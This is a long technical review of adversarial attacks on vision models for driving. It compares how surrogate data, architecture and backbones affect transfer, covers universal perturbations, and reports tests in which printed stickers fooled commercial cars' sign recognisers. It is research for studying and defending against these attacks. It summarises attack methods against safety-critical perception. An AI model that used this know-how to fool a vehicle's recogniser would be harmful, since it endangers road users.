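The result is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it first appears. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images too, which may account for part of the 5.9 points. Richards and colleagues define an attack's success as the drop from clean accuracy, and by that measure the attacks were less successful against the hardened models. The experiment also does not separate the effect of hardening the victim from that of hardening the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* found that surrogates trained on adversarial examples produce perturbations that transfer well, so the attacker's use of adversarial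 training may have caused some of the harm. Separating the two effects would require hardening one model at a time.

### Training data or architecture: a radar experiment

Richards and colleagues always gave the attacker the victim's architecture. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) varied both the architecture and the data. Their networks recognise six hand gestures, such as swiping left, from low-power indoor radar recordings, so the experiment involves neither camera vision nor driving.

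Nine people performed the gestures. The researchers put the recordings of four people in one training set and those of the other five in a second. They trained two networks on each set, a small one and one with about twelve times as many parameters. An attacker with the other group's recordings has surrogate data without near-duplicates of the target's training data, since no person appears in both sets. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks using a standard iterative method.

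| What the attacker has | Small victim | Large victim |
|---|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 100% | 100% |
| The victim's architecture and recordings of other people | 79% | 35% |
| The victim's training data, but the other architecture | 28% | 35% |
| Recordings of other people and the other architecture | 19% | 30% |

Having the victim's training data raised the success of an attacker with the wrong architecture by 9 points against the small victim and 5 against the large one. Having the right architecture raised the success of an attacker with other people's recordings by 60 points against the small victim and 5 against the large one. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried a slower, more elaborate attack and one that alters only the blank frames that pad short recordings. Across all three attacks, the training data added 3 to 9 points and the architecture added 5 to 60.

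Part of the 60-point difference may come from a time limit on computing each perturbation. The limit hampered attacks from the large network most, and the attacker without the small victim's architecture had to use the large one as a surrogate. Four or five people are a poor sample of how everyone gestures, so the two training sets probably differ more than two large samples from the same distribution would. This should exaggerate the benefit of having the victim's own data, yet that data still added less than 10 points.

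The experiment includes no attacker who has the training data and the architecture but not the weights, so it cannot show whether the training data would help more when the architectures match. This matters for driving because a developer may use a well-known architecture that an attacker can guess.

### Perturbations learned from paintings, comics and X-rays

In both of these experiments, the attacker's data came from the victim's domain. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) used data from outside that domain for one part of the attack. They trained a generator, a network that takes any image and returns a slightly altered version. Training adjusts the generator until an existing classifier misclassifies the altered images. The classifier stays fixed, and the images need no labels.

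The generators learned from about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics, 10,000 chest X-rays or the 1.2 million training photographs of ImageNet. They then altered ordinary ImageNet photographs to change a victim model's answers. In the best cases, generators trained on paintings or comics changed about 99% of the answers, so it seems that an attacker hardly needs images like the training data.

However, the classifier that judged the images during training was itself trained on data. The table shows the results against one victim, the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, when each pixel value can change by at most 10 of 255 steps. The last column covers generators trained on the same kind of images as the judging classifier, which were photographs for the first two rows and X-rays for the third.

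| Classifier used to train the generator | Its own training data | Paintings | Comics | Same kind of images as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 85.9% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| ChexNet | Chest X-rays | 47.1% | 48.5% | 40.8% |

Replacing photographs with paintings barely lowers the attack's success rate with VGG-16 and lowers it by about 7 percentage points with ResNet-152. Keeping the paintings but replacing ResNet-152 with an X-ray classifier lowers it by another 39 points. Random noise of the same size changes 23.6% of the answers, so the attack with paintings and the X-ray classifier is only about 24 points above noise, compared with 62 for paintings and ResNet-152. VGG-16 is also closely related to the victim model, which helps explain the high rates in the first row.

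Naseer and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with the same DenseNet-121 architecture as ChexNet. In this test, the shared architecture did not make up for the wrong domain. Generators trained with ChexNet changed only 20.5% to 31.8% of the classifier's answers, the lowest rates among the three victims, while noise changed 17.1%.

The abstract lists medical images alongside paintings and comics when it reports success rates of about 99%, but the main results near 99% come from paintings, comics and ImageNet photographs. The X-ray generators reached 88% against VGG-19 only with a limit of 32 steps, at which noise alone changed 61% of the answers. Even these results may reflect some indirect knowledge of photographs, because developers often start training medical classifiers from ImageNet weights, and Naseer and colleagues describe ChexNet only as a network trained to diagnose pneumonia.

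These results support treating the data used to optimise the attack separately from the data used to train the surrogate model. The optimisation images can come from a very different domain without weakening the attack much, provided that the surrogate was trained on data from the target model's domain. An attacker with holiday photographs and a downloaded sign classifier may therefore be better equipped than one with thousands of sign photographs and an X-ray classifier.

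### Public pretrained models as shared data

Many developers also start from a public pretrained network, or backbone, and fine-tune it on their own images. An attacker who downloads the same backbone has the weights from the first stage of training, even without any of the developer's images. This gives the attacker some knowledge of the model and indirect knowledge of its training data.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested how much this helps. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones. The classifiers differed in three further ways:

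- The fine-tuning data came from one of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of pets or photographs of flowers.
- The researchers either retrained the whole network or trained only the new layers on top of the backbone.
- They added either one or three such layers.

Attacks on each classifier used surrogates built on the same backbone, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. Transfer fell most when the attacker didn't know whether the developer had retrained the whole network. Using the wrong fine-tuning dataset reduced it less, and the number of added layers mattered least. When the developer had trained only the new layers, attacks succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks. They were much less effective when the developer had retrained the whole network, and matching the classifier's dataset and settings hardly helped.

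Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the backbone. It alters an image to make the backbone's internal description of it as different as possible from that of the original. The attacker needs no labels, no fine-tuning data and no knowledge of the victim's classes. This attack transferred better than almost all attacks from fine-tuned surrogates and remained effective even when the developer had retrained the whole network. It also did much better than an attack that queries the victim, but that comparison is weak evidence because the researchers allowed only ten queries per image, and they note that such attacks normally need between 1,000 and 100,000.

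Another test bears on how much the training data helps an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned pairs of classifiers from one backbone with the same dataset and settings, changing only the batch size, the number of images processed before each weight update. An attacker with one classifier of the pair knows everything about the other except its weights. On average, attacks made using only the backbone worked at least as well as attacks made using this nearly identical classifier.

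Knowing the fine-tuning data may still help an attacker. Both attackers have the backbone, so the better-informed one could run the backbone attack as well, and the comparison partly measures which attack method is better. It does show that at least one attack works without the developer's fine-tuning images. However, all four datasets contain ordinary photographs, and the experiment doesn't include a model trained from scratch, as a developer might train a sign recogniser.

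Two more recent papers assume the same kind of attacker. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker downloads a public encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into an internal description, but has no access to the tasks others use it for. The attacker tries to make any model built on the encoder produce a chosen label, even after fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) studies how to defend against such attacks and assumes that the defender doesn't know the encoder's original training data either. A developer who uses a public encoder can't protect the first stage of training by keeping its data secret, because the data belong to someone else and the resulting weights are public.

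In driving, this situation arises with vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Developers usually build these models by connecting a pretrained image encoder to a language model. A popular encoder is CLIP, a public network trained to match images with captions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) computes its perturbations on one version of CLIP and lists two victims, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, that contain the same version. Other victims in its tests, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, have different encoders.

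Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that the driving model Dolphins also uses that version of CLIP. They found that attacks transferred well among three driving models, which they attribute mainly to similar encoders. The three encoders are not identical, so the result concerns related pretrained models rather than a single shared one. Fine-tuning on driving data may offer some protection. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) used a public video encoder to attack three models, and Dolphins was less affected than the two general-purpose models. Dolphins also differs from them in architecture, so the driving data may not be the reason.

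An attacker still has to find out or guess which backbone the developer chose. If a carmaker pretrains its own network on private driving video, the attacker can't use the same backbone and has to rely on public models, which may have learned different patterns.

### Which difference costs the attacker most

Training the surrogate on the wrong domain probably weakens an attack more than anything else about the data. In experiments by Naseer and colleagues, this mismatch removed most of the attack's advantage over noise. Suya and colleagues likewise report that attacks with pretrained surrogates work better when the surrogate's training data partly overlap with the victim's than when there is no overlap.

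A mismatch in the label set is harder to rank because its effect depends on the attacker's goal. For an untargeted attack, the main problem is unpredictability, which the masked attack can reduce. A mismatch can make a targeted attack impossible, because the victim model may lack the class that the attacker wants. The attack on a backbone does not depend on the victim's classes, but the version that Arakelyan and colleagues tested does not aim for a particular wrong answer.

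The victim's exact images seem to matter least when the attacker has enough other images from the same domain. Having the exact images added less than 10 points in the radar study, and an attack from a public backbone worked without them. The results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet are the main evidence against this.

This order is a judgement, because the experiments use different victims, perturbation sizes and definitions of success. The change of domain was also extreme. Photographs of German and American roads resemble each other far more than either resembles a chest X-ray. In the linear example, a shift of 60 degrees caps the cosine at 0.5, but a shift of 20 degrees caps it at 0.94, so a mild mismatch might weaken an attack only slightly. None of these experiments changes the domain in small steps, such as from one camera, season or country to another, although an attacker with ordinary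 road images would usually face this kind of mismatch.

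## How many images the attacker needs

An attacker who has the victim's weights needs no surrogate model, and so needs images only to optimise the perturbation. If these images resemble what the victim's camera will record, the number needed depends mainly on whether the perturbation has to work on new frames, as a universal perturbation must.

### A universal perturbation for street scenes

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a segmentation network on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, scaled to half their original width and height. They then optimised perturbations on the same images and tested them on the 500 validation images, which they had not used to train the network or optimise the perturbations.

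For the attack that tries to make every image yield the same label map, the target was the label map of a single street in Mönchengladbach. Success is the share of pixels that receive the target's label. For the attack that hides pedestrians, the researchers used the 1,700 training images that contain them. Success is the share of pedestrian pixels that receive some other label.

| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Fixed map, training images | Fixed map, unseen images | Pedestrians hidden, training images | Pedestrians hidden, unseen images |
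|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 40% | 34% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 80.3% | 93% | 81% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 91.0% | 100% | 92% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 100% | 93% |

The fixed map works almost as well on unseen images as on the training images. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of images and to using the same target for all of them. The perturbation that hides pedestrians generalises less well. At a limit of 10 steps, it hides every pedestrian pixel in the training images but misses 8% in the unseen ones, and doubling the limit reduces that share by only one percentage point.

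The cause is overfitting. A perturbation for images of this size has about 1.57 million adjustable values, so it can fit details of the 1,700 images that other images don't share. To limit this, Metzen and colleagues repeated one 512 × 512 pattern across the image, which halves the number of values. They also varied the number of images from 100 to 1,700. The perturbation always hid nearly all pedestrian pixels in the images used to optimise it, but it generally worked better on unseen images when it was optimised on more images. An attacker who had 100 images and tested the perturbation only on those would not notice that it worked less well on others.

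The fixed-map perturbation weakened more on a different dataset than on unseen Cityscapes images. On CamVid, another collection of street scenes, it gave 78% of pixels the target label, compared with 91% on Cityscapes. The other perturbation hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels, down from 92%. Both were less effective on CamVid even though they were made with 2,975 images.

More images also do not make up for creating the perturbation on a different network from the one being attacked. When Metzen and colleagues applied the fixed-map perturbation to a second segmentation network, PSPNet, its agreement with the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, measured as the overlap of predicted and correct areas divided by their combined area. But its agreement with the attacker's map was only 9.5%, so the attack ruined the output without producing the map the attacker wanted.

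At the other extreme, Assion and colleagues demonstrate attacks on single images. They show sample results only for those images, so the results do not indicate how well the perturbations would work on the next frame.

### What an average over N images guarantees

The average score over the attacker's N images only estimates the average over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. It requires each image's score to be between 0 and 1, such as 0 if the perturbation fools the network and 1 if it doesn't. The logarithmic loss that attackers often optimise has no upper limit, so the inequality does not apply to it directly.

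For one fixed perturbation and N independent images, the probability that the sample average is off by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−2Nt²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence:

t = √( ln(40) / (2N) )

The margin is about 0.14 for N = 100, 0.04 for N = 1,000 and 0.014 for N = 10,000. If a perturbation fools 70 of 100 new images, the true rate is between about 56% and 84% with 95% confidence. The margin does not depend on the size of the images or the variety of streets in the distribution. For N = 1 the margin is 1.36, which is uninformative because the score always lies between 0 and 1.

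The inequality requires the attacker to fix the perturbation before looking at the images. An optimiser instead uses the images to search for the perturbation that does best on them, and some candidates do well by luck. To cover M candidates at once, the margin needs ln(40M) in place of ln(40). With 100 images and 1,000 candidates, it grows from 0.14 to 0.23. Real searches cover far more candidates. If each of the 1.57 million values can move up to 10 steps in either direction, it has 21 possible settings, and a margin covering all the combinations would be far above 1 even with 2,975 images.

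So theory of this kind could not have predicted the 1.7-point gap that Metzen and colleagues measured for the fixed map. The attacker has to set some images aside for testing. With 1,200 images, they could optimise on 1,000 and test the finished perturbation on the other 200, with a margin of error of about 0.10. The test becomes less reliable each time the attacker uses those images to make a choice. Metzen and colleagues used validation results to help choose the tile size and another setting of the pedestrian attack, so the 92% may be slightly too high.

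### Why video frames count for less

The inequality also requires independent images. Suppose the attacker has 3,000 images that show 100 signs in 30 frames each, as in GTSRB. Averaging the 30 results for each sign leaves 100 independent numbers between 0 and 1, so the guaranteed margin is 0.14. With 3,000 independent images, the margin would be 0.025.

The actual precision depends on how similar the frames are. If the results for two frames of the same sign have correlation r, averaging over the 3,000 frames is as precise as averaging over 3,000 / (1 + 29r) independent images, or about 194 images when r = 0.5. Filming more signs helps much more than filming the same ones at a higher frame rate. An attacker interested in a single sign would need separate drives past it, on different days and in different light.

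In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked end-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands. They had the networks' weights and optimised one perturbation for each of 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames. On simulated videos, changes of at most 2 steps shifted the steering of two networks by 29.2° and 25.6° on average. On real videos, changes of at most 5 steps shifted a third network's steering by only 3.5°.

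Zhang and colleagues call a perturbation universal if it works on most frames of a given recording. They tested each perturbation on the same frames they used to optimise it. In the simulated videos, a perturbation optimised on 18 frames of a stop for a pedestrian caused a steering error of 39.9° on one network, and one optimised on 66 frames of a stop at a red light caused an error of 41.9°. Using few frames makes little difference when the test contains no new ones, so the experiment does not establish whether a perturbation from 18 frames would work the next time the car met a pedestrian at the same place.

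### From ten thousand images to none

Studies of image classifiers have varied the number of images more widely, and most tested the attack on images that were not used to optimise it. They count an attack as successful if the label changes at all. *Universal adversarial perturbations* mainly used 10,000 training images from ImageNet, about ten per class. With 500 images, or one for every two classes, its perturbation still changed the label GoogLeNet gave to more than 30% of the validation images.

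*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) found that on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded far more often when its generator was trained on more images. A generator trained on 50 images, five per class, fooled a ResNet-101 on 17.1% of validation images. With 10,000 training images, the figure was 80.2%. The paper also claims that the amount of data has no significant effect on the generator's ability to learn, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

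Other methods need far fewer images. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reached a fooling rate of 56% with 16 images and found that larger batches made little difference. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that the number of ImageNet training images had minimal effect on two types of attack against a ResNet-50 whose weights the attacker knew. 100 images were enough for high fooling rates, even when the attack had to produce the label "grey owl".

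The method thus seems to matter at least as much as the number of images, although the studies also differ in networks and perturbation sizes. The goal matters too, because changing an image's single label, one of a thousand possible, is easier than removing every pedestrian from the segmentation map of a street while leaving the rest of the map unchanged. For removing pedestrians, the results of Metzen and colleagues are a better guide than any 16-image result on ImageNet.

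Some attackers who have the model's weights need no images. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes GD-UAP, a data-free method by Mopuri and colleagues, which looks for a perturbation that strongly activates the network's internal layers. According to the survey, GD-UAP works against both semantic segmentation and depth estimation.

All these numbers are for networks that were not trained to resist universal perturbations. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2019) trained networks, including one for Cityscapes, to resist them. Fooling these networks took clearly visible perturbations, which an attacker could not hide by using more images.

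### Whether the victim's own training images are better

The victim's training images differ from new images of the same streets only in that the developer fitted the network to them. This could make them more or less useful to an attacker than new images. A network is usually more confident on its training images, so a perturbation that overcomes this confidence may work even better on new ones. But the network's gradients on images it has partly memorised may be a poor guide to its gradients on other images.

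By the sampling argument, new images are better than training images, at least for testing. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the images are independent of everything that determines the score, including both the network and the perturbation. Training images violate this assumption because the network was fitted to them. Even for a perturbation chosen in advance, the success rate on 1,000 training images could differ systematically from the rate on the road, and adding more training images would not correct the difference.

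Metzen and colleagues fitted both the network and the perturbation to the training images. The gap between their results on training and unseen images combines the effects of both, so it does not show which images are better for optimising a perturbation. For the fixed map, the combined effect is at most 1.7 points, so either both effects are small or they partly cancel out. A direct test would optimise one perturbation on training images and another on the same number of new images from the same distribution, then try both on a third set. None of these studies reports such a test.

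There is evidence that attacks can work with images the victim was not trained on, but not that these work as well as the training images. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports that an attack built from 32 ImageNet validation images fooled VGG16 on more than half of 10,000 other images, and that larger sets did better. That attacker has no access to the weights and queries the victim for labels. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), a small replication of the 2016 method, the attacker has the weights and uses 1,000 validation images, 50 from each of 20 classes. The fooling rate was 56%, below the target of 80%, and the paper attributes the shortfall to the small number of images. The algorithm measures this rate on the same images it optimises on, so the rate on other images could be lower.

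### Training a surrogate on twenty images

Without the weights, the attacker also needs images to train a surrogate model, and a neural network trained from scratch on a handful of pictures usually just memorises them. Li, Guo and Chen (2020) tried to avoid this problem in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*. Their "no-box" attacker cannot query the victim, has neither its training set nor a pretrained model, and can gather only a few images of the same kind.

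The attacker trains an auto-encoder, a network that takes an image and outputs another, instead of a classifier. In the most successful approach, the attacker has at most 20 images from two classes and picks one image from each class as that class's prototype. The auto-encoder is trained to turn every image into the prototype of its class, which it can do only by telling the classes apart. The strongest variant has 20 decoders, the parts of the network that produce the output image, each with its own randomly chosen pair of prototypes. The attacker then perturbs an image so that the output moves away from the correct prototype and towards the other class.

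Li, Guo and Chen attacked 5,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the average accuracy of eight well-known classifiers, which was 87.6% before the attack. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate model | Training images | Accuracy, changes up to 26 steps | Accuracy, changes up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Auto-encoder that copies its input | 20 | 57.8% | 65.1% |
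| Auto-encoder that turns rotated images upright | 20 | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Auto-encoder with prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the victims' dataset | 1.2 million | 36.3% | 39.2% |

With the larger perturbation, 20 images did better than the victims' entire training set, but with the smaller one they did worse. The comparison favours the small surrogates, because the researchers gave them, but not the ResNet-50, an extra attack step to improve transfer. The perturbations are also large, and sometimes have visible patterns like moiré. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need a large training set to do damage with perturbations of this size, but it doesn't show that 20 images are as good as 1.2 million.

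The result is similar for faces. With ten images per surrogate, the attack reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.4%, close to the 14.3% achieved with a model trained on millions of faces. With smaller perturbations, accuracy was 33.7% using the ten-image surrogates and 21.9% using the model trained on millions of faces. On ImageNet, the method worked reasonably well with only two images, although the prototype version improved with more images.

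A surrogate doesn't need to be accurate to be usable. The prototype models classified only 73% of new images correctly in a two-way choice, where guessing gives 50%. Suya and colleagues suggest that attackers judge their data by how close a surrogate comes to the victim's accuracy. That test would probably have ruled these models out.

In these experiments, the small training set always includes the image under attack, so the surrogate is tailored to a picture the attacker already has. Attacking a driving system with a sticker on a sign is harder, because the sticker has to work on frames the camera has not yet captured. Li, Guo and Chen did not test universal perturbations, which are meant to work across many images.

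There was little follow-up work, at least until 2023. Suya and colleagues list only two attacks that train a shallow surrogate on a few images from the victim's distribution without queries. They mention a study in which attacks became much weaker with less data, but that study does not report how little data reduces success to near chance. They also say that experiments on the quantity of data are generally lacking. This lack of research matters little for common traffic signs, since public datasets contain thousands of labelled pictures of them, but it matters more for a rare sign, of which the attacker may find only a few examples.

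## What tests on driving models and commercial cars show

Researchers have used surrogates trained on public datasets to attack a few production cars, whose training data are unknown to outsiders. Others have measured how well attacks transfer between networks that segment street scenes, usually with both networks trained on the same public images. In both kinds of test, the surrogate and victim also differ in ways unrelated to data, so a success rate alone does not measure what an attacker loses without the training set.

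### Production cars with unknown training data

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) report what they believe was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign recogniser. They trained two surrogate classifiers on 11,400 GTSRB images of speed-limit signs in eight classes. The surrogates read 98% and 98.5% of the speed signs correctly. The attacks were targeted, for example to make a recogniser read a 50 km/h sign as 100 km/h.

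The researchers used these photographs only to train the surrogates. They optimised each perturbation on a high-resolution print template of a sign. At every step, software randomly tilted, resized and brightened the template.

Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of the perturbed signs to fool the car, so they looked for promising ones before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from different angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres, and ran the photographs through a classifier with a different architecture. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the unaltered sign. The researchers picked a smaller set of these by hand and printed it at full size. The screening classifier, which reached 99.6% accuracy on the GTSRB speed signs, was probably trained on the same images as the surrogates.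 If so, the screening tested transfer between different architectures trained on the same data.

On a test track in the Negev desert, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car reported the speed they had chosen, or if its recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They recorded a failure if the car did not respond to the sign.

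The 40% applies only to signs that passed the screening. If the researchers printed 30 signs, for example, 12 would have worked, which is less than 1% of the original candidates. Some of the rejected candidates might also have worked, but nobody tried them on the car. The manufacturer's training set could have included GTSRB, which was already public. The experiment shows that an attacker who knows nothing about a car's training data can succeed by trying many candidates, but not how many fewer an attacker with the real training set would have needed.

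The attacks did much worse in a later, broader test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tried to hide signs from them with printed stickers. They call the cars C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. They rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and computed each on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For stop signs, they downloaded surrogates pretrained on Microsoft COCO, a general collection of photographs. For 25 mph speed limit signs, they trained the surrogates themselves on ARTS, a dataset of traffic signs.

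Three attacks and two surrogates gave six combinations for each sign that a car could recognise, or 30 in total. The researchers ran each combination three times.

| Car and sign | Surrogates' training data | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | COCO | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | COCO | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | ARTS | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | ARTS | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | ARTS | 0 of 6 |

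Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the papers that introduced the attacks, the average success rate for transfer to other models was 51.6%. The two combinations that worked hid C2's stop sign in all three runs. One of them used RP2, which had the lowest originally reported transfer rate of the three attacks, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and its developers had also reported success against a commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here.

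The two successes also depended on the surrogate's architecture. RP2 worked against C2 when the researchers computed it on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLOv5, while SIB worked with YOLOv5 but not with Faster R-CNN. In each case, changing the architecture reduced the successes from three out of three to none, even though the attack, the car and the surrogate's training data (COCO) stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models from these brands may use different recognisers, so the figure is better read as an upper limit.

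### How a car's memory defeats a hiding attack

Most earlier studies measured an attack by the share of video frames in which the network missed the sign, but a commercial car does not show its driver a result for every frame. In three of the four cars, the system stores a detected sign and its position until the car has passed the sign. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation and suspect that it is much of the reason the attacks failed.

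They tested it by showing an unaltered sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hiding the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then driving past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, whereas software that only tracks an object from frame to frame typically keeps it for three seconds at most. C1 did not keep the stop sign in memory in any run.

With such a memory, one successful detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack. Divide the approach to the sign into m stretches, each just long enough for a detection that the car will remember. Let f_i be the probability that the attack hides the sign throughout stretch i. The probability that it hides the sign during the whole approach is then

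f_1 · f_2 · … · f_m.

If the approach has five stretches and f_i is 0.8 in each, the average is 80%, but the attack hides the sign for the whole approach only about 33% of the time. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist needs only one false detection, and with the same values the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%.

Wang and colleagues use this calculation to estimate success against a whole system from frame-by-frame results. It treats the stretches as independent, so it probably underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed. A sticker that fools a network at 20 metres is more likely than average to also fool it at 15 metres.

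The test conditions also made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park they used, and started about 50 metres from the sign. Covering that distance takes about 22 seconds at that speed, but less than 4 at 30 mph. If one second is enough for a lasting detection, the slow approach gives the recogniser up to 22 chances to detect the sign instead of about 4. An attack that succeeds in 90% of one-second stretches would hide the sign throughout about 66% of fast approaches but only 10% of slow ones. Some of the attacks that failed in the car park might therefore work at normal speed.

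### Why missing training data is not the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues also tested the three attacks on research detectors whose weights they knew, so they needed no surrogate. They used printed stop signs outdoors and measured how well the attacks transferred to six other detectors. The table gives the average success over all distances up to 30 metres, then the estimated success against a car that keeps signs in memory.

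| Attack | Weights known, average | Weights known, with memory | Transfer, average | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

When tests account for the car's memory of signs it has already detected, RP2 and FTE fail in more than nine out of ten approaches to the sign, even when the attacker has the model's weights. Both attacks work poorly at certain distances. FTE, for example, hides the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, which gives the car plenty of time to detect it. More training data would not help this attacker, who already has the network.

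The transfer results support the same conclusion. The surrogate and victim models are well-known public detectors, usually trained on COCO, so they had probably learned from the same images. The estimated success rate with memory still averaged only 12.6%. On the two cars that recognise stop signs, 2 of 12 combinations worked, or about 17%. One more or one fewer success would have changed that figure by eight points, and the cars drove more slowly than the estimate assumes. But the comparison gives no evidence that unknown training data made the cars harder to attack than the research models.

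Memory does not fully explain the failures either. C1 had no lasting memory of stop signs, yet all six attacks failed against it. Speed-limit attacks failed in all 18 combinations, including the six against C2, the only car with a vulnerable stop-sign function. The ARTS images may have been a poor match for the manufacturers' training data. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that manufacturers may tune their systems to recognise certain types of sign more accurately. The cars' cameras, image processing and network architectures are also unknown, and any of these could stop an attack from transferring.

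Only a manufacturer could easily separate these causes. It could train one surrogate on the car's own training images and another with the same architecture on public images, then test attacks from both on the same car. Any consistent difference would show how much access to the training data helps an attacker.

Because the cars have memory, an attack's goal can also matter more than the attacker's data. One version of SIB makes the network detect a stop sign that isn't there, and another hides a sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that, when memory is taken into account, the first version succeeds 64.2% of the time when transferred to other models, compared with 12.4% for the second. The attacker's data and method are broadly the same in both cases.

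### "Black-box" tests with a shared training set

Transfer tests on segmentation networks often use a surrogate and a victim trained on the same images, sometimes even when the attacker is assumed to have no access to those images.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state in *SegTrans* that their attacker has no information about the victim model or its training data. In their experiments, however, they pair surrogates and victims within a single dataset, either Cityscapes or PASCAL VOC, and describe no separate training sets, so the surrogate very probably learned from the victim's own images. The attacker has only black-box knowledge of the model but in effect has the full training data.

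Segmentation networks use an object's surroundings, such as the motorcycle under a rider, to identify the object, and each architecture does this differently. The SegTrans attack repeatedly hides most of the image, leaves random rectangles visible, and computes the perturbation from those. This is meant to make the perturbation depend less on how the surrogate uses the surroundings. The attack produces a separate perturbation for every image and changes no colour value by more than 8 of 255 steps.

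Song and colleagues measure success by the drop in the victim's mean intersection over union, the overlap score that Metzen and colleagues also used. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet victim scored about 61 out of 100 before the attack. SegTrans lowered the score by 48 to 51 points, depending on the surrogate, while PGD, a standard method, lowered it by 16 to 20. Both attacks used the same data and surrogates, so the gap of about 30 points came from the method.

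SegTrans achieves part of this gain, but probably not all of it, by changing the image more. Based on the paper's measure of image quality, SegTrans typically changed each colour value by about 7.5 steps, compared with about 3.2 for PGD. Another standard attack, MI-FGSM, changed each value by about 6.4 steps and lowered the score by 31 to 34 points.

An attack optimised on one model may not work on another, even if both were trained on the same dataset. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes. The researchers optimised one square patch for each network on the Cityscapes training images, then tested every patch on every network. For these tests, they pasted the patch into the centre of the validation images, where it covered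 about 2% of the picture. The table compares the results with those for a patch of random noise.

| Victim | Score with random patch | Drop from the victim's own patch | Largest drop from another network's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| ICNet | 65.6 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1 | 6.1 | None |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4 | 38.5 | None |
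| SegFormer | 81.2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |

The patches worked on new street scenes but not on other networks. A patch made for one of the three PIDNet models had almost no effect even on the other two, which differ from it mainly in size. An attacker who had the complete Cityscapes training set but made these patches for the wrong network would have gained practically nothing.

The two studies' results differ so much partly because SegTrans can alter the whole image and fit each perturbation to the exact frame under attack, while a printed patch has to work on every frame from a small area. Shekhar and colleagues also optimised each patch for a single network without trying to make it transfer, so their results are little evidence about patches optimised on several networks at once, which they name as their next goal. But a patch is closer to a physical attack, so its failure to transfer is more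 relevant to real roads than SegTrans's high scores.

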